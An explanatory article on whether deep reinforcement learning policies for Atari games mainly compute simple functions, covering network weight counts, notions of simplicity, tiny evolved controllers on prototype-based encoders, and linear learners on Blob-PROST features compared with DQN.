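# Do deep reinforcement learning policies mainly compute simple transformations of their input?

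## What the question asks and what would answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes, and sometimes what it remembers, to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with several layers, which often takes raw images as input and may have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Some researchers suspect that most of the network only recognises what is on the screen, and that choosing an action once that is done is simple, perhaps a handful of weighted sums.

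Much of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software of the same name (ALE), which became the standard way to train and test agents on these games. ALE emulates the console and turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent observes the screen, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 combinations of joystick and button. The reward is usually the change in score.

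An Atari 2600 cartridge typically held 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code, and the console had 128 bytes of working memory to keep track of the whole game. *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2018) describes most of the games as movement in two dimensions, with rules that apply mainly when sprites intersect. Sprites are small movable images, such as a ball or a spaceship, that the console draws over the background. For example, a ball bounces when it touches the bat, and the score goes up when a bullet touches an alien.

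### From pixels to an action

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network (DQN) directly on these screens. They shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked the last four, because a single frame omits information such as which way a ball is travelling. The network's input is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

The network outputs one number per action, an estimate of the action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. A reward n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor, typically a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. To play, the agent takes the action with the largest value. Other training methods have the network output a probability for each action instead. The usual last step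 is then the softmax, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) for raw outputs z. Either way, the last step compares a few weighted sums.

In 2015 the same group published a larger version in the journal *Nature*, which performed above human level on 29 of 49 games, according to the survey. Stronger agents have long since surpassed it, but its network, the "Nature CNN", is still a common baseline. The network has three convolutional layers, followed by a dense layer and a dense output layer. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and computes the same weighted sums at every position. In a dense layer, every unit receives every input. After each layer except the last, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without ReLU, the layers together would compute a single linear map.

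The weights can be counted from the layer shapes in the code listing of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The first layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 × 8 pixels in four frames, so it has 32 × 256 = 8,192 weights. Adding one offset per filter brings the total to 8,224. For a game with all 18 actions, the other layers can be counted in the same way.

| Layer | Shape | Weights | Share of weights | Multiplications per decision |
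|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8 × 4 | 8,224 | 0.5% | 3,276,800 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4 × 32 | 32,832 | 1.9% | 2,654,208 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3 × 64 | 36,928 | 2.2% | 1,806,336 |
| First dense layer | 3,136 inputs, 512 units | 1,606,144 | 94.8% | 1,605,632 |
| Output | 512 inputs, 18 actions | 9,234 | 0.5% | 9,216 |
| Total | | 1,693,362 | | 9,352,192 |

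*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) gives the same total. About 95% of the weights are in one dense layer, and well under 1% are in the final linear map. The table's last column shows that the multiplications are distributed very differently. The three convolutions have under 5% of the weights but do about 83% of the multiplications, because a convolutional filter applies its few weights at hundreds of positions, while a dense layer uses each weight once. Similarly, in a larger image agent that *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) describes layer by layer, one convolution has 0.94% of the network's 4.4 million weights and does about 16% of the arithmetic.

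The weight count also depends on where one divides the network. People who hold the simple-policy view divide an agent into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a controller, which turns the features into an action. In a single network, the controller is however many of the last layers one chooses to include. It has 0.5% of the weights if the big dense layer counts as part of the encoder, and 95% if that layer counts as part of the controller. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) puts the layer in the encoder. It reuses a trained DQN up to and including the 512 units, freezes that part on the assumption that it already recognises the image well, and trains eight more hidden layers on top. The assumption may be fine for that purpose, but the architecture doesn't require dividing the network there.

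### Three claims in one

Cuccu and colleagues put the view plainly. When a giant network learns a fairly simple task, they write, "only a small part of what is learned is the actual policy". Their own experiment, in which controllers of 6 to 18 neurons played several Atari games, belongs to the next section. The view bundles together at least three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

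- (a) Given good features, the decision is nearly linear: a weighted sum per action, and the largest wins.
- (b) The features are themselves shallow functions of the image, something like one comparison with a stored picture.
- (c) The network performs no iterated computation, such as a search through possible futures.

One version of claim (a) is true of the Nature CNN by construction. Its output layer is linear, so the decision is exactly linear in the 512 numbers that feed that layer, however complicated the earlier layers are. The claim is informative only if someone defines the features independently of the network, for instance as the positions and speeds of the sprites.

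Bellemare and colleagues gave one of their linear learners all 1,024 bits of the console's memory, plus the logical AND of every pair, and it did no better overall than learners that worked from the screen. They suggest that the image carries structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits. So complete information about the game is not enough to make the decision linear. A designer or a layer of the network also has to turn that information into features that a linear learner can use.

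Claim (b), which is about that work, looks plausible for Atari because a sprite tends to look much the same wherever it appears, so a fixed template could pick it out. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides indirect evidence. It keeps the three convolutional layers of a Nature CNN at their random starting weights and trains only the later layers. Some of these agents learned to play Breakout competently when the experimenters gradually raised the chance that the emulator would repeat the previous action, but training failed when that chance was 25% from the start. So the convolutional filters need not be learned, at least in Breakout. This does not show that shallow features suffice, because the input still passes through three convolutional layers and then two trained hidden layers.

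Atari provides a clear example of the alternative to claim (c). Bellemare and colleagues also tested UCT, a search method that uses the emulator to play out possible futures and spends more simulations on the promising ones. It took about 15 seconds to choose each action. In the game Asterix it scored 290,700, against 987 for their best learning agent. The Nature CNN makes each decision in a single pass through five layers, so it could do a few steps of lookahead at most. Claim (c) is in doubt mainly for networks that feed their activity back into themselves and can run the same layers repeatedly. It is sometimes false for these networks, since researchers have found agents that plan internally in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

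### What "simple" can mean

All three claims depend on the word "simple", which has several reasonable meanings. A policy can be simple because it has few weights, few layers, or a short description, as a program or a rule that fits on a page. It can also be simple because it has few linear pieces. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear inside each, so the number of regions measures how far the whole network is from linear.

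A small example sets these against each other. Take the "tent" function on the interval from 0 to 1, which climbs from 0 to 1 over the first half and comes back down over the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds it from three ReLU units:

m(x) = ReLU( 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) )

Feeding the output into a second copy of the same three units, and then a third, turns the graph into a zigzag. Each extra copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so n copies give 2ⁿ pieces, as *Local large deviations for linear-region growth in random piecewise-linear networks* (2026) notes. Ten copies use 30 units and produce 1,024 pieces.

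This function is very simple by weight count and even simpler by description ("apply the tent ten times"). It is very complicated by number of linear pieces, and this network uses 20 layers to compute it. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same zigzag on that interval, but each of its units can bend the line at only one point, so it needs at least 1,023 units. That network has few layers but many weights. Whether the function counts as simple therefore depends on the measure and on which network computes it.

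Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a general form of this. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can match to within an average error of 1/64. However, *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) finds that in wide networks with random weights and one input, each unit adds about one bend on average, so the exponential zigzag is possible but far from typical. Neither result covers trained networks.

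The disagreement can also go the other way. A policy that computes each of 18 action values as one weighted sum of the 28,224 pixel values has one layer and a single linear piece. But it has 508,050 weights, more than six times as many as the Nature CNN's three convolutions combined, and may have no short description. UCT, which is the opposite of simple under claim (c), can be written in a short piece of pseudocode.

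### A simple policy exists, or the network is simple

The question is mostly about mechanism, meaning what a large trained network computes and how. If a tiny policy scores as well as the large network, this shows only that some simple policy scores well. It is easy to mistake this for proof that the large network also computes something simple.

If a high-scoring network computes something simple, then a simple high-scoring policy exists, though the converse need not hold. A proof that no such policy exists would therefore refute the mechanism claim, but it would be hard to find, because a failed search for a small policy may only mean that the search was poor. Rusu and colleagues cite earlier findings that small DQNs trained from scratch do considerably worse than large ones. They still think it likely that the final policy needs little of the large network's capacity and that the extra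 size mainly helps with training.

There are two gaps in the other direction. The first is that two policies can behave identically in a game and still differ as functions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 small networks to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi that must finish five jobs before its fuel runs out. Using a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach, they found that 82 of the 100 behaved identically and always finished. Yet many of the 82 differed in which inputs mattered most to their output. The input rankings printed in the paper differ modestly, mostly by swaps between neighbouring places, and ranking inputs is only one way to examine how a network works. The policies differed more clearly on a longer task. When five of them had to finish seven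 jobs instead of five, two always failed, one always succeeded, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.94.

Two networks can also differ in how they compute their outputs even when those outputs agree on every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour and draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, the other from ordinary gradient training. Because the input is just a position on a grid, the paper can show what each hidden neuron does over all inputs. The evolved network had largely separate, reusable parts, while the trained one had a tangle of redundant fragments. These are toy networks that don't play games, but they are enough to show that such a difference is possible.

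In Atari games, too, a high score can come from a long search or from a learned imitation of one, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Rusu and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which a learner trained to imitate the choices of UCT, a search algorithm, reached superhuman scores.

"Scores well" is also ambiguous. Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat every learning agent they tried in Tennis and Double Dunk, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. Rusu and colleagues warn that many Atari games are so predictable that an agent could memorise a sequence of button presses and replay it while barely using the screen input.

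Different experiments therefore answer different parts of the question. Tiny controllers and shallow learners can show that a simple policy is enough for a task. Distillation, which trains a new and usually smaller policy to imitate a trained one, can show this too, and a close imitation also limits what the original can be doing in the situations tested. Pruning deletes weights or units from the trained network itself, so it gives more direct evidence of how that network works, provided that nobody retrains the remainder until it has become a different network. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts some fact, such as the ball's position, from the activations of a hidden layer. It can show that the fact is present in a linearly readable form, but not that later layers use it. Testing whether they do requires changing the network's internals. Ablation removes or zeroes part of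 the network to see which behaviour disappears, and an intervention sets internal activations to chosen values to check whether the agent's actions change as predicted. Altered games change something on the screen or in the rules to find out which cues the policy depends on. They can expose a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action in training but is not what the task depends on, without revealing how the network uses it.

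## Tiny networks on a learned library of image prototypes

If only a small part of a large network is the policy, a much smaller network should suffice once image recognition is removed and the network receives a short list of features instead. Cuccu and colleagues tried this in 2018. Their encoder describes each screen as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each image in a library that grows during training. Their controller is a single layer with one neuron per available action, so it has six neurons in Qbert and 18 in games that use every combination of joystick and button. *Playing Atari with few neurons* (Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux, 2021) extended the experiment from 10 games to 15.

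### From a screen to a row of bits

The encoder first shrinks the screen to 70 × 80 grey pixels, or 5,600 numbers between 0 and 1. It then compares this image with its prototypes, which are image fragments of the same size that it stored earlier. In the original papers, a prototype is called a centroid and the library is called a dictionary.

The encoding algorithm, Direct Residuals Sparse Coding (DRSC), describes the image as a sum of a few prototypes. It tracks a residual, the part of the image it has not yet accounted for.

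1. Set every digit of the code to 0 and the residual to the whole image.
2. Measure the distance from the residual to each prototype by adding up the differences over all pixels, and pick the nearest prototype.
3. Set that prototype's digit to 1 and subtract the prototype from the residual.
4. Replace every negative number in the residual with 0.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the residual adds up to less than a threshold ε, or the code contains Ω ones.

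A negative number in step 4 means the prototype is brighter than the residual at that pixel. Most compression methods would count this as an error, but DRSC ignores it because the purpose is to tell screens apart, not to redraw them accurately. Unlike standard sparse coding, DRSC also never goes back to try a different combination of prototypes, so it is fast enough to run on every frame.

Suppose a dictionary of four-pixel images has two prototypes, A = (1,1,0,0) and B = (0,0,0,1), and the image to encode is (1,1,1,0). The absolute differences add up to 1 for A and 4 for B, so DRSC picks A, leaving the residual (0,0,1,0). Neither prototype matches this residual, but if the settings allow a second pick, the algorithm still takes the nearest one, which is now B, at distance 2 against 3 for A. Subtracting B gives (0,0,1,−1), and the −1 becomes 0. The residual is unchanged, but the code is now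 (1,1), and its second digit represents a lit fourth pixel that the image doesn't have. The cap Ω limits the number of such false digits when the dictionary lacks the right prototype.

### How the library grows

An algorithm called Increasing Dictionary Vector Quantization (IDVQ) adds missing prototypes to the dictionary. It starts with an empty dictionary and runs between rounds of play on a random sample of the frames that the agents have just seen. It encodes each frame with DRSC, subtracts the sum of the selected prototypes from the frame, and again sets negative numbers to zero. If what remains adds up to more than a threshold δ, IDVQ adds it to the dictionary as a new prototype.

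In the example, the selected prototypes add up to (1,1,0,1), or to (1,1,0,0) if DRSC stopped after picking A. Either way, the positive residual is (0,0,1,0), which IDVQ stores as a third prototype, C. The next time the same image appears, DRSC picks A and then C, which matches the rest of the image exactly, and returns the code (1,0,1).

The dictionary starts empty, so IDVQ adds the first frame whole. This frame usually shows the opening scene, which is mostly background. Later prototypes hold whatever has changed since. For Qbert, Cuccu and colleagues show prototypes of the cubes that the player has lit, the player's character and an enemy. IDVQ never adjusts a prototype after adding it.

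The dictionary grows because nobody can collect all the pictures in advance. An agent must beat the first level to see the enemies of the second, and it can't beat the first until the encoder recognises the enemies there. Random images didn't work as prototypes, since they are all about equally unlike any Atari screen and produced nearly the same code for every frame. Random convolutional filters were good enough for the Breakout agents in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but DRSC compares each prototype only with the full screen, and the result gets little further processing before it determines the action.

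A prototype also represents a sprite at a specific position. B and C in the example could be the same one-pixel ball in two positions, but each would need its own dictionary entry, and the controller would have to learn separate weights for each. A convolutional filter would use the same weights for both positions.

Setting negative numbers to zero can also make IDVQ miss a dark sprite on a bright background. Suppose the only prototype is the background, (1,1,1,1), and the sprite changes the image to (1,1,0,1). Subtracting the background gives (0,0,-1,0), which becomes all zeros. The image therefore gets the same code as the empty background, and IDVQ doesn't add the sprite to the dictionary.

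By the end of training, the dictionary typically held 30 to 50 prototypes. In games with many small moving parts it could hold more than 100, and larger dictionaries tended to go with higher scores in those games. The computer could not handle more than 150 prototypes.

### The controller

Call the number of prototypes k and the number of neurons n. At each step, every neuron receives the k digits of the code, the n outputs that the layer produced one step earlier, and a constant 1. Leaving aside any function that squashes the result, the outputs are

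yₜ = W cₜ + U yₜ₋₁ + b

where cₜ is the code, yₜ₋₁ holds the previous outputs and W, U and b contain the weights. The agent takes the action whose neuron has the largest output. There is no hidden layer.

With k prototypes and n neurons, each neuron has k + n + 1 weights, so the controller has n(k + n + 1). With 150 prototypes, this gives 6 × 157 = 942 weights for six neurons and 18 × 169 = 3,042 for 18. With a more typical 40 prototypes, the totals are 282 and 1,062, close to the usual range of 300 to 1,000 that Cuccu and colleagues report. The Nature CNN has about 1.69 million weights.

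That comparison leaves out the dictionary. If each prototype contains 5,600 numbers, 40 of them contain 224,000 and 150 contain 840,000, about half the number of weights in the Nature CNN. Cuccu and colleagues compare their 3,000 weights with the roughly 436,000 of earlier evolved networks, but those 436,000 also process the image. A prototype isn't quite like a layer of weights, since most of its pixels are probably zero and it isn't tuned to raise the score. Still, a full description of the agent would be fairly long, even though its controller is tiny.

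The matrix U gives the controller a memory, which it probably needs to track movement because the encoder handles one frame at a time instead of the four that DQN receives. But memory also allows an agent to act without using the screen image. For example, suppose two neurons ignore the code. The first has a constant input of 1 and subtracts its own previous output, while the second copies the first neuron's previous output. Starting from (0,0), the outputs are (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) and so on, so the agent alternates between two actions forever. Cuccu and colleagues found that their controllers could learn sequences well enough to cope with a randomly delayed start, a common safeguard against memorised play. They switched to five random seeds, which fix the game's random events, so that each controller had to play five separate games.

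### Evolving a network that gains inputs

Most deep reinforcement learning works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Cuccu and colleagues instead used neuroevolution, which samples many settings of the weights, plays the game with each and favours those with the highest total score. Their method, a version of Exponential Natural Evolution Strategy (XNES), samples the controller's weights from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve. The distribution has a mean for each weight, a variance that sets how widely the method searches around that mean, and a covariance for each pair of weights, which allows them to vary together.

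In each generation, XNES draws 18 to 42 complete sets of weights from a distribution, and the network plays the game with each set. XNES then moves the distribution's mean towards the sets that scored well and stretches the distribution in the directions that helped. The only feedback is one total score per set, which doesn't show which action earned which point.

The controllers are small partly because this search only works for small networks. For 3,042 weights, the table of variances and covariances has over 9 million entries, and the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of weights.

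Whenever IDVQ adds a prototype, every neuron gains an input and the distribution gains n dimensions. The new weights get a mean of zero, a variance of 0.0001 and no covariance with the old ones. For example, if a single neuron has two inputs and a constant, its means (μ₁, μ₂, μ_b) become (μ₁, μ₂, 0, 0, μ_b) after two new prototypes. An input with a weight of zero has no effect, so the network with the mean weights behaves as it did before. The small variance lets the search start exploring the new weights.

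Cuccu and colleagues correctly describe the enlarged network as mathematically equivalent to the old one, but the agent can still change because a new prototype can alter the digits for the old ones. In the four-pixel example, adding C changed the code from (1,1) to (1,0,1). The digit for B went from 1 to 0, so the neurons' outputs can change even though no weight has changed.

### What the controllers scored

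The 2021 paper uses 15 games that run in OpenAI's Gym software at the same screen resolution and have no three-dimensional perspective. Hardware limits narrowed the list further. All games used the same settings. Training lasted 100 generations, or two to three hours on one 32-core machine. Each game lasted at most 200 decisions, or 1,000 frames (about 17 seconds of play). One run therefore used at most 42 × 5 × 1,000 × 100 = 21 million frames.

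The main comparison is with other evolved networks. HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested it on Atari, and a page by the university describes a population of 100 agents that evolved for 250 generations. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI evolved the weights of a convolutional network directly, using a billion frames per game. Their method is called OpenAI ES below. A few games also have scores from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates its best networks, and from NSRA-ES, an evolution strategy that rewards new behaviour as well as points.

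For reference, Cuccu and colleagues also list *Agent57* (2020), the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 standard games. *Agent57* measures progress with a human-normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for the average human:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The last column below applies this formula to the tiny controllers.

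| Game | Tiny controller | HyperNEAT | OpenAI ES | Random play | Average human | Agent57 | Tiny controller, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 900 | 1,394 | 686 | 124 | 2,630 | 61,508 | 31% |
| Bowling | 82 | 135.8 | 30 | 23 | 161 | 251 | 43% |
| Demon Attack | 325 | 3,590 | 1,166.5 | 152 | 1,971 | 143,161 | 10% |
| Enduro | 7.4 | 93.6 | 95 | 0 | 861 | 2,368 | 1% |
| Fishing Derby | −10 | −49 | −49 | −92 | −39 | 87 | 155% |
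| Frostbite | 300 | 2,260 | 370 | 65 | 4,335 | 541,281 | 6% |
| Gravitar | 1,100 | 370 | 805 | 173 | 3,351 | 19,214 | 29% |
| Kangaroo | 1,200 | 800 | 11,200 | 52 | 3,035 | 24,034 | 38% |
| Name This Game | 920 | 6,742 | 4,503 | 2,292 | 8,049 | 54,387 | −24% |
| Phoenix | 4,600 | 1,762 | 4,041 | 761 | 7,243 | 908,264 | 59% |
| Qbert | 1,250 | 695 | 147.5 | 164 | 13,455 | 580,329 | 8% |
| Seaquest | 320 | 716 | 1,390 | 68 | 42,055 | 999,998 | 1% |
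| Space Invaders | 830 | 1,251 | 678.5 | 148 | 1,669 | 48,681 | 45% |
| Star Gunner | 1,200 | 2,720 | 1,470 | 664 | 10,250 | 839,574 | 6% |
| Time Pilot | 4,600 | 7,340 | 4,970 | 3,568 | 5,229 | 405,425 | 62% |

The tiny controllers are competitive with other evolved networks on some games, but score far below the best agents of the time. They beat HyperNEAT on 5 of the 15 games and OpenAI ES on 7. They beat the genetic algorithm on one of the five games where both have scores. They beat NSRA-ES on none of four, but came close to it in Gravitar (1,100 against 1,140) and Qbert (1,250 against 1,350). They exceeded the average human only in Fishing Derby. Their median human-normalised score is 29%, compared with 1,933% for Agent57 across its 57 games.

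Some numbers in the table are uncertain. Cuccu and colleagues list HyperNEAT's score in Demon Attack as 3,590, but Salimans and colleagues list it as 14,620. The tiny controllers have one score per game, with no indication of how much it varied between runs.

In Name This Game, the controller scored 920 and random play scored 2,292, although the 2021 paper also claims that the method clearly beats random play in every game. The cap of 1,000 frames, or about 17 seconds, may explain the difference. If the random agent played full games, it had much longer to collect points, and the controller may well have been ahead when it reached the cap. In that case, the comparisons with humans and Agent57 are also uneven, and the controllers may be better than the table suggests.

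The cap explains little for Qbert, at least. When Cuccu and colleagues removed it in a separate run, doubled the population and trained for 300 generations, the score rose only from 1,250 to 1,450. They count Qbert as a success because they consider it one of the harder games and think it requires strategic planning, but the average human scored more than nine times as much. The tiny controller clearly beat the large OpenAI ES network, but that network did slightly worse than random play.

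That failure came from the training method. Salimans and colleagues used the same type of convolutional network as A3C, which trains with gradients, and A3C scored 13,752 in Qbert, about 93 times as much as OpenAI ES. OpenAI ES beat A3C on 23 of 51 games, so it was not a weak method in general. But a low score from a large network may only mean that training failed, so outscoring it with six neurons doesn't show that the large network's capacity was unnecessary.

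The same caution applies to the tiny controllers' best results against other agents. In Bowling, Gravitar and Frostbite, they beat all three gradient-trained agents that Salimans and colleagues list, and in some cases OpenAI ES or HyperNEAT too. In Gravitar, the tiny controller scored 1,100, while DQN, A3C and the related A2C scored between 217 and 270. This is evidence that a small policy can do better than several large networks did. But all of these agents were far below human level in the three games, so probably none of them had learned to play well.

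Agent57's scores depend heavily on how long it is trained. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored 614 in Berzerk and 34 in Bowling after a billion frames, less than the tiny controllers. After 90 billion frames it scored about 31,600 and 240, although the Berzerk score varied enormously between runs. MEME, the more efficient agent that the paper introduces, scored about 7,000 and 262 after 200 million frames.

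### Whether the encoder already does part of the deciding

Cuccu and colleagues conclude that the decisions in these games can be made by "relatively simple functions". This conclusion holds only if the encoder contributes nothing to the decision. They argue that the encoder can't contribute because it uses only "basic, linear operations", and that the tiny network must therefore contain the whole policy.

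They are right that the encoder can't contain a learned policy. The score influences which prototypes IDVQ stores only indirectly, because better agents reach new screens. But an encoder can make a decision much easier without being trained for it. Subtracting a prototype is a linear operation, but the encoder also picks the nearest prototype and sets negative numbers to zero, which are nonlinear operations.

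Suppose a ball can be in one of four columns, and the right move is left when the ball is in column 1 or 4 and right when it is in column 2 or 3. If the controller receives the column number x and chooses by the sign of wx + b, it can't represent this rule, because the sign changes at most once as x increases. If it instead receives a separate input for each column, equal to 1 when the ball is there and 0 otherwise, the weights +1, −1, −1, +1 represent the rule. The rule is linear only in the second set of features. Prototypes that mark a sprite at a fixed position are features of this kind.

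A one-layer controller doesn't by itself imply a simple policy. If every screen had its own prototype, the controller would be a lookup table with one row per screen, and any policy without memory would count as linear, however complicated. These agents are far from that extreme, since they have at most 150 prototypes and several are active at once.

Even with these features, a single layer can't represent some simple rules, such as firing only when a cannon is lined up with an alien. Suppose the cannon is at the bottom of the screen and the alien at the top, each can be in column 1 or 2, and the features have one digit for each position. The controller's score for firing minus its score for waiting is then a sum f(i) + g(j), where i is the alien's column and j the cannon's. To fire only when the two line up, f(1) + g(1) and f(2) + g(2) must both be positive, while f(1) + g(2) and f(2) +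 g(1) must both be negative. But each pair adds up to f(1) + f(2) + g(1) + g(2), which can't be both positive and negative.

The controller can still chase the alien, however. With f(i) = i and g(j) = −j, the sum is positive exactly when the alien is to the right of the cannon, so the controller can move the cannon towards it. Policies of this kind may earn a fair number of points in a shooting game. To fire only when the two are lined up, the agent would need help from another component, possibly its memory or the encoder. The encoder could help because a prototype stores everything new in a frame at once, so it may contain both sprites. The encoder would then be computing part of the decision.

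The experiments suggest that the encoder matters a good deal. Without the two encoding algorithms, performance levelled off in every game, and Cuccu and colleagues couldn't get above 640 in Qbert, about half their score with the algorithms. The score therefore depends on the encoder and controller together, though the experiments don't show whether the encoder contributes to the decision or only cleans up the input.

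The networks' memory also makes it less accurate to call them linear. In a summary published in 2020, Cuccu and colleagues called the network "equivalent to a simple linear controller". The 2021 paper more carefully describes such networks as closely related to linear controllers, but with recurrent connections added. The six-neuron network has only 36 of these connections and the largest network has 324, but the example of the two alternating neurons shows that very few are enough to produce behaviour that doesn't depend on the current screen. Training the same controllers with U set to zero would show how much of the score depends on the recurrent connections.

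Such small networks have the advantage that a person can read them. Each prototype is a picture, and its weights indicate which actions it favours. Cuccu and colleagues give the example of a sprite with weights of 0 for up, 0.3 for left, 0.4 for right, 1.3 for down, 1.0 for jump and 0.5 for doing nothing. They write that this biases the agent towards going up, but the largest weight is for down. Apart from that slip, reading the weights this way is sound for a single step, as long as the active digits correspond to things on the screen. The four-pixel example showed that they sometimes don't. The memory also makes it harder to read how the agent behaves over many steps.

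Cuccu and colleagues found that in some Atari games, a nearly linear controller on top of shallow features can score well above random play. This result concerns claims (a) and (b) as statements about games. It doesn't show what a trained DQN computes, since they didn't examine one.

### Limits and open tests

Cuccu and colleagues report that the encoder works poorly when large parts of the screen scroll, flash or contain moving decorations that have little to do with the state of the game, because every change registers as something new to store. They attribute the weak results in Name This Game and Kangaroo to many small moving parts, which would require more prototypes than their computer could handle.

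They explain the low scores on Demon Attack and Seaquest differently, writing that these games have complex dynamics that are "difficult to learn with such tiny networks". If so, the controller limits the scores in these games, which is evidence against the idea that decisions in Atari games are simple in general. But the low scores could also come from the short training or the poor features, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

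They hoped that small policies would overfit less, relying less on peculiarities of the training games. A network with few weights can represent fewer functions, so it can memorise less. But they did not test this, and they note that the encoder could overfit even if the controller doesn't. Overfitting was possible in this setup because the five random seeds stayed the same throughout training. With 200 decisions per game, each controller faced at most 1,000 decisions in total, and the largest controllers had about 3,000 weights.

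The code is public as *Deep Neuroevolution experiments* (giuse, 2018), and its last recorded change was in December 2019. As future work, Cuccu and colleagues suggested replacing the dictionary with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore images, or putting a deep network on top of the features. *World Models*, also from 2018, had already combined an autoencoder with a small evolved controller.

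Testing a deeper controller on the same features would be especially useful. Every controller in the two main papers has a single layer, so their results can't establish whether six neurons scored 1,250 in Qbert because the policy was too small, because the prototypes left out something important or because the evolutionary search ended too early. If a larger controller with the same dictionary reached 13,000, the decision would need more than a weighted sum of those features. If it also stayed near 1,250 despite thorough training, the encoder would have to be leaving out necessary information.

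## Linear and shallow controllers on other features

The tiny controller scored 1,250 in Qbert. Another linear learner averaged 6,947, and its best run reached 14,449, above the average human score. So a single layer can score much higher than 1,250, at least with different features and more training.

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, built this learner to find out why DQN had clearly beaten earlier linear methods. They suspected that DQN owed more of its success to its network's design than to the features it learned in each game. Its convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears, their small size suits the small objects in Atari games, and its stacked input frames reveal movement. They added a simple version of each property to a linear learner, one at a time, and measured the gain.

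### Offsets between coloured blobs

The starting point was an older feature set, Basic, which divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles. For each tile and each of the console's 128 colours, it records 1 if the tile contains the colour and 0 otherwise. A linear learner can use these features to react to red in a particular tile, but not to red just above yellow.

Liang and colleagues then added offsets in space. Each of these features records whether two colours appear anywhere on the screen in a particular relative position. For example, one digit is 1 if there is yellow three tiles below red. They also added offsets in time, which compare the current screen with the screen five frames earlier, so a digit can indicate that something white has moved two tiles to the right. Finally, they replaced single pixels with blobs, which are connected regions of one colour, allowing for small gaps. The program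 records which tile of a finer 40 × 30 grid contains each blob's centre.

The full set is called Blob-PROST, where PROST stands for "pairwise relative offsets in space and time". Let B(c, r, k) be 1 if the tile in column c and row r contains the centre of a blob of colour k, and 0 otherwise. The spatial feature for colours k₁ and k₂ and offset (i, j) is

φ = max over all c and r of B(c, r, k₁) · B(c + i, r + j, k₂)

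The product is 1 only if both blobs are present, and the maximum is 1 if that happens anywhere on the screen.

The 79 × 59 possible offsets and 128 × 128 ordered pairs of colours make 76,365,824 features in time. In space, swapping the colours and reversing the offset describes the same pair, so there are about half as many features, 38,182,976. Another 153,600 features record the positions of single blobs, for a total of 114,702,400.

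The learner gives each action a value that is a weighted sum of these features. This takes only one trained layer, but the layer can be large. With 18 actions, it could need over 2 billion weights, about 1,200 times as many as the Nature CNN. Most of the features never occur in practice because a frame contains few blobs (as few as six in Pong). The agent needed 50 megabytes of memory in Pong and 9 gigabytes in Battle Zone.

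Each addition helped in most games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the best earlier linear learner scored −19.2, and offsets in space alone raised this to 4.9 after the same amount of training. In longer runs, the average was 10.9 with offsets in space, 18.9 with offsets in time as well, and 20.1 with blobs. The controller was a weighted sum in every case, so the improvement came entirely from the features.

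### The linear learner against DQN

Liang and colleagues trained Blob-PROST 24 times on each of the 49 games from the 2015 DQN paper, for 200 million frames per run. DQN trained for equally long, but its developers reported only one run per game and chose the best weights from any point in training, so the results are not strictly comparable.

Averaged over the 49 games, 41% of Blob-PROST runs beat DQN's score, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two methods were equally good. The median of the 24 runs beat DQN in 21 games, and the best run did in 32. The win in Tennis is suspect because Blob-PROST averaged 0.0 against DQN's −2.5, and an agent can score 0 by not playing.

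The table shows the 13 games that also appear in the experiments with six to 18 neurons. It includes Agent57, the deep agent from 2020.

| Game | Tiny controller | Blob-PROST, average | Blob-PROST, best run | DQN | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 82 | 59 | 91 | 42 | 251 |
| Demon Attack | 325 | 1,746 | 2,166 | 9,711 | 143,161 |
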